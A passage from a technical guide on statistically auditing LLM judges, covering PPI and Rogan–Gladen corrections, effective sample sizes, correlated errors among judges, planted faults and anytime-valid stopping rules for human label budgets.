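N is the number of verdicts and n is the number of human labels. As in the paired comparison for self-preference, the variance of the difference is roughly the discordance rate, here 0.05. The first term is 0.166/100,000 and the second is about 0.05/300, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second. The standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 2.3 points for the 300 human labels alone. Increasing the verdicts to a million would leave it at 1.3 points, while increasing the human labels to 1,200 would halve it.

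Without the correction, the team would report 21% with a 95% margin of only 0.25 points, and the interval would miss the true value.

The correction works even if nobody knows why the judge errs. Arawjo constructs an example in which a developer rewrites the instructions for an AI writing tool, making its texts better and shorter. The true gain is 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but the judge rewards length and scores the new version 0.08 points lower. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

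If the judge is poor, subtracting its noisy error can make the estimate worse than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ in the example is 0.83, which lowers the standard error to 1.2 points. In large samples, the estimate with the best λ is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

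Either version estimates what the graders would have said about all 100,000 answers. If the graders overlook a fifth of the bad ones, the corrected estimate will leave out that fifth too.

### The older correction by error rates

Rogan and Gladen published another correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It uses the same equation that Choi and colleagues apply to human graders, with the judge in the grader's place:

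share of bad answers = (share the judge flags − f)/(s − f)

Here s is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and f is its false-alarm rate. In the example, the judge flags 54 of the 60 bad answers in the sample and 9 of the 240 good ones, so s is 90% and f is 3.75%. The formula gives (21 − 3.75)/(90 − 3.75), or 20%. This matches the PPI estimate but has more random error, because dividing by s − f magnifies any error in the numerator.

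| Method, with 300 human labels | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.3 points | 300 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.5 points | about 750 |
| PPI | 1.3 points | about 950 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 1.2 points | about 1,050 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, treated a random 10% of the votes as known, and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the answers. The 90% intervals for the win rate were on average 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is almost too wide to be informative. The usual formula,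 applied to the 41 to 49 known votes alone, would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the comparison shows no sign that the judges improved the estimate. In one of the three pairs, both judges were only slightly better than random guessing.

The older Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over PPI when the labelled answers come from a different batch than the one being measured. Suppose a judge flags 80% of bad answers and 4% of good ones, and people labelled a batch in which 10% were bad. The judge flagged 11.6% of that batch, 1.6 points too many. In a new batch with 20% bad answers, it flags 19.2%. PPI subtracts the old 1.6 points and gives 17.6%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. However, it assumes that the judge's miss and false-alarm rates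 stay the same in the new batch, which a team can't verify without new labels. If the team draws its 300 answers at random from the batch it wants to describe, PPI is the better choice.

Choi and colleagues measured how often the older correction needs fewer human labels than direct grading to reach the same precision. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and each model judged the other seven's answers, giving 56 pairs of model and judge. The correction needed fewer labels for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and for none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

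The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, where direct grading would have taken 1.45 times as many human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as a judge took four times as many human labels as direct grading. Running the judge also costs money, so even in the six favourable pairs it saved money only when the price of a human label was above a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

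These ratios are optimistic in one respect, since they assume the team can pick the ideal mix of right and wrong answers to label, and they leave out the work of finding them. But they apply to the Rogan–Gladen correction and would be better with PPI++. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of the correct answers and 40.2% of the wrong ones. Its pooled figures imply a ratio of about 0.25 for Rogan–Gladen, which would quadruple the labelling work, and 1.24 for PPI++, which would save a fifth of it.

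### How many human labels a judge can replace

The gain from PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdict and the human label. Arawjo gives the effective sample size as

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

When there are far more verdicts than labels, n labels are worth close to n/(1 − ρ²). In the example with 20% bad answers, ρ² is 0.72, so 300 labels are worth about 1,050. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better with pass/fail verdicts and a random sample of labels unless it also uses information about the individual items.

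They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. In that case, the verdicts can at most double the effective sample size, however many there are. This is common because developers often need to grade a new model that is better than the available judges. If the new model's answers are bad in 5% of cases and the judge is wrong in 5%, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, 300 human labels combined with the verdicts give only about as much precision as 390 labels alone.

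The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, or when a strong model grades a weak one. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the graded model, the maximum gain is a factor of 2/ε. A tenfold gain requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes, and even then it isn't guaranteed. In the example with 20% bad answers, the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes, so the maximum gain is a factor of 8, but the actual gain is 3.5.

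In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with pass/fail verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass/fail verdicts helped a little, and raised the gain for Llama 3 70B slightly above two as well. In the earlier studies they review, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

High agreement does not guarantee a high correlation. Suppose 2.6% of answers are bad and a judge flags 2.6% of answers at random. The judge agrees with people on 95% of answers and reports the right share of bad ones, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are bad, so the effective sample size stays at 300.

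High agreement doesn't make the uncorrected verdicts safe either. In Arawjo's simulations of tests at the 5% level, false findings on rating scales were most frequent when agreement, by several measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90, and fell to 5% only above 0.99. For pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa did reduce the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce a false finding about 37% of the time. This is probably because a judge's bias is easier to detect when its verdicts contain little random noise.

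Arawjo's software package evalstats applies PPI to common statistical tests. Based on the simulations, he recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, where the effective sample size grew by 57% on average and by 36% in the worst case. Below 0.2, he considers the judge not worth using. For pass/fail verdicts, these thresholds correspond to a kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The package reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and the recommended minimum is 30 per condition. The team also needs separate data for improving the judge's instructions. If it tunes the judge on the labels used for the correction, the judge fits those items unusually well and the correction is too small.

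A team can also use the correlation to plan the number of labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* starts from n*, the number of human labels the study would need without a judge. Solving its variance equation for the number needed with a judge gives

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − ρ²))

In the paper's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 verdicts, 65 human labels are enough, and with 400 verdicts the formula gives 93. Adding more verdicts can't reduce the number of human labels needed below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

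The value of ρ² must come from a pilot study, and a pilot that overestimates it leaves the main study too small. If the true value in this example is 0.4 instead of 0.7, the 65 labels are equivalent to 106 instead of 200. Planning with a low estimate avoids this. Giving more of the human labels to the kinds of items on which the judge is less reliable saves at most 12.9% of the labels in the paper's examples.

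### Why the gain does not extend to the judge's errors

So far, the goal has been to estimate the share of bad answers. An audit of the judge instead measures the difference between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. PPI uses this difference as its correction term and estimates it entirely from the labelled sample. PPI makes the estimate of answer quality more precise because the judge's errors vary less than the answers do, but it does not reveal judge errors absent from the 300 labelled answers.

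The judge's verdicts add little to a search for grave misjudgments, which are bad outputs that the judge passed. Every passed output has the same verdict, so the verdict can't be correlated with whether a passed output is bad. The team can still use the verdicts to skip flagged outputs when looking for misses, which saves 5% of the checks if the judge flags 5% of outputs. The rest of the calculation for rare errors is unchanged.

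Even the share of bad outputs is hard to estimate this way when it is low. The following table assumes 100,000 verdicts from the earlier judge, which has a 20% miss rate and a 4% false-alarm rate.

| Share of bad outputs | What 300 human labels are worth with PPI | With PPI++ and the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 660 | about 730 |
| 10% | about 480 | about 610 |
| 1% | about 75 | about 340 |
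| 0.1% | about 8 | about 305 |

With 1% bad outputs, the judge's false alarms vary more than the quantity the team wants to measure, so plain PPI loses three quarters of the information in the human labels. PPI++ avoids this by giving the verdicts a small weight, but the verdicts then add little. The team also has to estimate that weight, which is hard to do well from 300 labels that include only three bad outputs.

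Self-preference is a less extreme case. The 100,000 verdicts give the judge's win rate for its own family almost exactly, so the remaining uncertainty is about the human win rate. Plain PPI gains nothing, because its correction term, the average difference on the labelled pairs, is the same estimate of self-preference as before. PPI++ does somewhat better. If both win rates are near 50%, it reduces the variance per pair from D to D × (1 − D), where D is the discordance rate.

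At 30% discordance, detecting a bias of 3.4 points then takes about 1,430 labelled pairs instead of 2,040. With 300 pairs, the minimum detectable bias falls from 8.9 to 7.4 points. The saving is useful but shrinks as the judge gets better. At 10% discordance, it is only 10%, with about 610 pairs needed instead of 680.

### When the sample contains no disagreement

Suppose the judge and the graders agree on all 300 labelled answers. The estimated correction and its estimated variance are then both zero. Only the first term of the variance remains, which is 0.16/100,000 if 20% of answers are bad, so the 95% interval shrinks to about ±0.25 points. If the claim is only about these 100,000 answers, the first term is also zero, because the team has the judge's verdict on every one, and the interval has zero width.

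This is the same failure as the normal formula's interval from 0% to 0% after a clean audit. Under the exact bound, the error rate could still be as high as 0.99%. If all those errors go in one direction, the true share of bad answers could be almost one percentage point away from the estimate, four times the stated margin. If a judge wrongly passes 0.5% of all answers, 22% of such audits will show no disagreement, and the reported interval will miss the true share in nearly all of those clean audits.

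Arawjo warns that PPI treats a judge with 100% agreement as perfect and that evalstats does not yet guard against this. As a temporary remedy, he suggests adding two invented items to the labelled sample in each condition, one with a false alarm and one with a miss. They leave the estimated correction at zero but give it some variance. In this example, the margin grows from 0.25 to about 0.95 points, close to what the exact bound allows. The team should disclose the invented items and report the exact bound on the judge's error rate separately.

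### What a second judge can contribute

A second LLM judge can sometimes reveal mistakes that the audited judge's own verdicts can't. If the second judge also grades all 100,000 answers, the team can treat each disagreement as a prediction that the first judge is wrong. It can then estimate the first judge's error rate by applying PPI++ to these predictions, with the human labels correcting them.

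Suppose the first judge is wrong on 5% of answers, and the second disagrees with 60% of its wrong verdicts and 5% of its correct ones. Then 300 human labels estimate the first judge's error rate about as precisely as 375 would without the second judge. Dorner and colleagues' limit also applies here, so a second judge that is right no more often than the first can at most double the effective sample size. In Choi and colleagues' data, too, the most useful judge was a strong model checking a much weaker one. A team with a clearly better second judge would usually do better to replace the first with it.

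An outside judge can reduce the number of human labels needed to measure self-preference if it predicts human choices better than the audited judge. If the outside judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs instead of 30%, detecting a bias of 3.4 points takes about 1,090 labelled pairs instead of 1,430. The human labels also correct for preferences that both judges share, which comparing the judges directly would miss.

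For rare errors, the second judge's false alarms cancel almost all of the benefit. If 0.1% of the verdicts are grave misjudgments and the second judge disagrees with 5% of the sound ones, about 80 in 81 disagreements are false alarms, and 300 human labels combined with its verdicts give an estimate only as precise as 302 labels would alone. If it disagreed with only 0.1% of the sound verdicts, the 300 labels would be worth about 390. Its disagreements can still help a team decide which verdicts people should check first.

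## Audit designs that get more from the same human hours

Teams often have some idea where serious misjudgments are likely, for example from a second judge, a topic filter or past failures. They can use that knowledge to choose which verdicts people check. They can also create their own test cases, or stop checking once the evidence is strong enough. Each design needs fewer labels for some purposes but gives misleading results for others.

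### Checking risky verdicts more often

Suppose the team marks 2,000 of the 100,000 verdicts as risky because the questions concern weapons or medication. It checks a random 150 of these and a random 150 of the other 98,000. Judge B has passed 150 dangerous answers. If 120 of them are in the risky group, the audit finds nine on average. A random sample of 300 from all the verdicts would find 0.45 on average.

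Dividing the nine errors by the 300 checks gives an error rate of 3%, twenty times the true rate. Weighting each group by its share of all verdicts corrects this. Each checked verdict represents about 13 verdicts in the risky group and 653 in the other group. All nine errors were in the risky group, so they count as 120.

If the 150 checks in the other group find nothing, the upper bound for that group is 1.98%, so about 1,940 grave misjudgments could remain there. The bound for the whole batch was 990 after 300 random checks that found nothing. The next table shows how dividing the 300 checks differently affects both results.

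| Checks: risky / other | Grave misjudgments found on average | Most that could remain in the other group after clean checks there |
|---|---|---|
| 6 / 294 (as in a random sample) | 0.45 | about 990 |
| 50 / 250 | 3 | about 1,170 |
| 150 / 150 | 9 | about 1,940 |
| 250 / 50 | 15 | about 5,700 |
| 300 / 0 | 18 | no bound |

Auditors can find failures by checking the risky group, but they also need to check the other group to put an upper limit on how many failures could remain there. Broadwater and Broadwater similarly distinguish their search for hidden failures from active testing, which selects test items to estimate a model's performance efficiently.

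For estimating the overall error rate, Jerzy Neyman published the best division in 1934. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, gives the version that allows for different costs:

checks in a group ∝ share of verdicts × standard deviation / √(cost per check)

If all verdicts take equally long to check, the split in the example is 65 risky verdicts and 235 others. The standard error of the estimated rate falls from 0.22 to 0.13 percentage points. Random checking would need about 940 checks to be that precise. If risky verdicts took four times as long to check as the others, the ratio of risky to other checks would halve.

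This calculation assumes that the team knows roughly how common errors are in each group. The estimate is also less reliable than its standard error suggests. In 93% of such audits, the 235 checks in the other group find no errors, so the estimate leaves out the 30 that are there. In the remaining 7%, the checks find at least one, and each error found adds 417 to the estimate.

Importance sampling extends the idea to single verdicts. Each verdict gets its own probability π of being checked, based on a risk score, and

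estimated number of errors = sum of 1/π over all errors found

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also describes a variant that divides the weighted errors by the sum of all weights to get a rate. In theory, the best sampling rule selects only wrong verdicts, but as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out, nobody can follow it without already having the labels.

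A poor risk score can badly distort the estimate. If the score gives a wrong verdict a 1 in 10,000 chance of being drawn and the audit draws it, that one error counts as 10,000. If the chance is zero, the error can never enter the estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring* therefore combines both methods. It first divides the items into groups, then uses the scores only within each group, which limits the harm from unreliable scores.

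Groups also let the team reweight the results if the mix of questions changes later. But guaranteeing a separate interval for every group takes many more checks. Hait shows that with J equally large groups, adding up the separate intervals makes the overall interval at least √J times as wide as one from a pooled sample. With four groups, the team would need at least four times as many checks for the same overall precision.

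### Checking where judges disagree

A team can also have several LLM judges grade every answer and send people only the items on which the judges disagree. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, but they make many of the same ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the same effective-sample-size formula as for verdicts from one conversation, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

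The nine judges' majority label was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 pairs. At least one judge dissented on 681 pairs, and people who checked all of these would find about 251 of the errors. The judges were unanimous on the other 319 pairs but wrong on 29 of them, and a team that reviewed only disagreements would never find those 29 errors. If the judges had made mistakes independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous labels would have been wrong, not 9.1%.

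Checking only disputed pairs would not have been very efficient either. The majority was wrong on 37% of them, compared with 28% of all pairs, so 300 checks would have found about 111 errors instead of 84.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and some of those have no clear answer. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. Choosing one judge per developer did not help, and each of the three most correlated pairs of judges combined models from two different developers.

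Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, though it was higher among the most accurate frontier models tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. More accurate judges make fewer mistakes, but a second accurate judge may be less likely to catch the ones the first still makes.

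Asking the same judge several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) formed juries by sampling one model repeatedly on 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors were independent.

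| Judges | Correlation between errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli: nine models, choosing the better answer | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues: ten models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Yang and colleagues: one Qwen3 model, five votes | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| Yang and colleagues: one MiniMax model, five votes | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |

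If two judges each miss 20% of 1,000 bad outputs and their errors are independent, the second judge will miss 40 of the 200 that the first missed. With a correlation of 0.39, it will miss about 103 of them, so people who check only disagreements can find at most about 97 of the first judge's misses.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) contains cases of this kind. Its three LLM judges all passed 45 of 1,000 proofs that a human grader had failed. The human may have been wrong about some of these. When GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of them without seeing the earlier grades, it agreed with the human on 15 and with the judges on 10.

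Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with cheaper, faster decision models. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper's possible explanations include overly literal reading and similar training, but its data can't separate them.

Disagreement is therefore best used as one way to mark verdicts as risky. The team still needs to check a random sample of the verdicts on which all judges agree, and the bound for that group depends only on those checks.

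*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* used simulated data to compare several rules for selecting items when estimating an average. Choosing items by how uncertain the judges were did about as well as choosing at random, and choosing by how much they disagreed did markedly worse. In theory, the best rule samples an item more often when its human label is harder to predict. An approximation of that rule, learned during the audit, needed about 10% fewer labels than random selection.

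*Metric Match* uses other judges to choose the one sample that people grade. It draws 20 random samples and keeps the one on which the audited judge's correlation with the other judges is closest to its correlation with them on all items. The method needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. By design, it trades an unbiased estimate for a smaller average error. If all the judges share a blind spot, a sample that looks typical by their scores may not be typical by human scores.

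### Planting known bad outputs

Since bad outputs are rare, a team can write some itself, plant them among the outputs the judge sees, and count how many it passes. If the judge catches all 59 planted outputs, the upper bound on its miss rate for outputs of that kind is 5%. Random checks would take about 295 hours to reach the same bound at a base rate of 1%. Writing the 59 outputs would take about 30 hours, even at half an hour each.

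The judge should also grade the same output without the fault, because it may flag both versions for an unrelated reason. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in the records of AI agents at work and tested a judge that sees only the outcome. For 200 of these faults, the judge received exactly the same text with and without the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, although it had no means of detecting any of them. A better measure is

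detection = share of faulty versions flagged − share of clean versions flagged

This was zero for the outcome judge. A judge that used the same model but examined each step flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

The result also depends on which faults the team plants. *EngTrace* (2025) inserted 120 defects into sound solutions to engineering problems. Half were single wrong digits, and half were conceptual defects that misstated a rule or formula without changing any number. The four LLM judges labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors, and the paper's fixed rules caught none of them. A test set with only wrong digits could not have revealed this weakness.

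If the team plants only some of the kinds of fault that occur in practice, the bound on the miss rate for all bad outputs is much weaker. Suppose half of the real bad outputs have kinds of fault the team didn't plant. Even if the judge catches all 59 planted faults, it could miss 5% of the real bad outputs with those kinds of fault and all of the others, so its overall miss rate could be above 50%.

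Such a test set can quickly become incomplete. In the coffee-ordering assistant's conversations, Zhang and colleagues found nine recurring problems in the first batch, seven more in the second and another 14 in the third. A set based on the first batch would have covered 9 of the 30 problems found. Several of the later problems came from attempts to fix earlier ones.

People also tend to plant faults that are easy to recognise. At MagicSchool, Rohlfs and colleagues dropped borderline cases from their 570 planted failures. Even before the revision, at least half of the 21 judges caught every case written for them. Some models both wrote failures and served as judges, which could make the test even easier. Rohlfs and colleagues describe the set as a check on severe cases, not an estimate of the share of real failures caught. It would show if a revision made a judge miss obvious harm.

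### Stopping once the evidence is strong enough

Ordinary 95% confidence intervals are valid only if the number of checks is fixed in advance, because each extra look at the data is another opportunity to mistake chance variation for a real effect.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured this in simulated surveys where people chose between invented political candidates whose attributes had no effect on the choices. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, found an effect at some point in about 35% of the surveys. In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), six equally good models answered 2,000 questions, and ordinary methods ranked them at 200 points along the way. Those methods wrongly ranked some models above others in 30% to 51% of runs, but in under 4% when applied only once.

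The traditional remedy is a group sequential design, which sets a few looks at the data in advance and applies a stricter significance threshold at each. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) notes that this requires a rigid schedule. Anytime-valid methods remain correct no matter how often the team checks the results or when it stops.

Many of them work like a bet. Suppose the team wants to show that a judge's rate of grave misjudgments is below 1%. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the rate is 1% or more, choosing odds suited to a rate of 0.2%. Each check multiplies the stake by

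0.998/0.99 = 1.0081 if the verdict is sound

0.002/0.01 = 0.2 if it is a grave misjudgment

If the true rate is 1% or higher, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check its stake after every verdict, stop when it reaches 20, and claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

| Grave misjudgments found | Checks needed if fixed in advance | Checks needed with freedom to stop |
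|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

The freedom to stop requires about a quarter more checks for any given number of errors, but it means an early error does not end the audit. A judge with a true error rate of 0.2% has a 55% chance of passing a fixed test of 299 checks with no errors allowed. With the bet, it eventually passes, after about 620 checks on average. The team could also bet everything on finding no errors. The stake would then reach 20 after 299 clean checks, the same number as in the fixed test, but a single error would reduce it to zero.

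The same approach works for self-preference, and stopping early saves the most when the bias is large. In the survey simulations, studies with moderate effects often had at least a 50% chance of stopping early, and many saved more than a quarter of the planned sample on average. Stopping early saves little when the effect is small, because the anytime-valid interval is wider than an ordinary one. In large samples, by the paper's formula, it extends at least 3.03 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval.

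*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference* describes a method that lets auditors stop at any time and also selects which items people grade. LLM judges first score each new item. The method then uses their scores and earlier human labels to predict how uncertain the item's human label is. Items with more uncertain labels have a higher chance of a human check, and every item has at least a set minimum chance. Labels from items that were less likely to be checked get correspondingly more weight.

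In one test, the method estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with human votes on Chatbot Arena. It needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, while the next best anytime-valid method needed about 1,100. Across all its experiments, the paper reports savings of roughly 10% to 25%. But these are savings over other methods that allow free stopping. The agreement rate was about 62%, and for a rate like that, an ordinary random sample fixed in advance gives an interval of the same width with about 360 labels:

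1.96² × 0.62 × 0.38 / 0.05² = 362

A team that can decide on its sample size beforehand would therefore do better with the simple design in this case.

In the paper's simulation of judges that all fail on the same roughly 8% of items, the intervals stayed valid each time the results were checked, and the method needed fewer labels than its competitors. Every item had some chance of a human check, so reviewers could find the shared errors, which they would miss if they saw only the items on which judges disagreed. The simulation estimated an average of 50%, not a rare error rate. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the mix of items stays the same.

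Some Bayesian statisticians see no need for such corrections. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) bases its stopping rules for LLM tests on the principle that the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the team stopped. It requires items in random order and warns against adaptive selection and changes in the model during the test. The posterior is right if the prior is, but unlike the 95% guarantee, it doesn't limit how often a bad judge passes. A team with a uniform prior that stops once it is 95% sure the error rate is below 1% would stop at almost the same points as a team that keeps recalculating the ordinary bound, so a judge with a true rate of exactly 1% has the same 9% chance of passing at one of the first three points.

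### Dividing 3,000 labels

Suppose the team can collect 3,000 human labels, which takes 150 hours at three minutes each. It wants to find Judge B's grave misjudgments and measure the judge's tilt towards its own family. As before, 120 of the 150 grave misjudgments are among the 2,000 risky verdicts, and the judge and people disagree on 5% of verdicts.

Each check in the larger group of 98,000 verdicts can help both to find rare errors and to measure self-preference, provided graders record how serious each error is and the team knows which model wrote each answer. The team draws half of these checks from answers by the judge's own model family and half from answers by other families. The extra checks in the risky group mainly help find rare errors, since that group makes up only 2% of all verdicts.

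| Checks: risky / other | Grave misjudgments found on average | Most that could remain in the other group after clean checks there | Tilt detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 2,940 | 4.5 | about 100 | 2.3 points |
| 500 / 2,500 | 31 | about 120 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 / 2,000 | 61 | about 150 | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 / 1,000 | 120 | about 290 | 4.0 points |

The second plan is a good compromise. It finds about seven times as many grave misjudgments as a proportional sample, and the other two results are only slightly worse. A team that mainly wants examples for improving the judge might prefer the third plan.

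The 2,500 checks in the other group have a 46% chance of finding no grave misjudgment. If they find one, the bound rises from about 120 to about 190. If they find none but the graders notice only 80% of such errors, the bound is about 150. The team should fix the number of checks in this group in advance or use an anytime-valid bound. It can stop checking the risky group once it has enough examples and move the remaining labels to the other group, as long as that decision does not depend on the other group's results.

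Sharing labels works only if both goals concern the same verdicts. If the judge passes or fails answers for safety but chooses between pairs of answers for a leaderboard, the team has to divide the budget. With 30% disagreement on the pairs, detecting a same-family preference of 3.4 points takes 2,040 labels. The remaining 960 could cover 500 risky verdicts and 460 from the rest. If those 460 included no grave misjudgments, the group they came from could still contain about 640, more than five times as many as under the shared plan.
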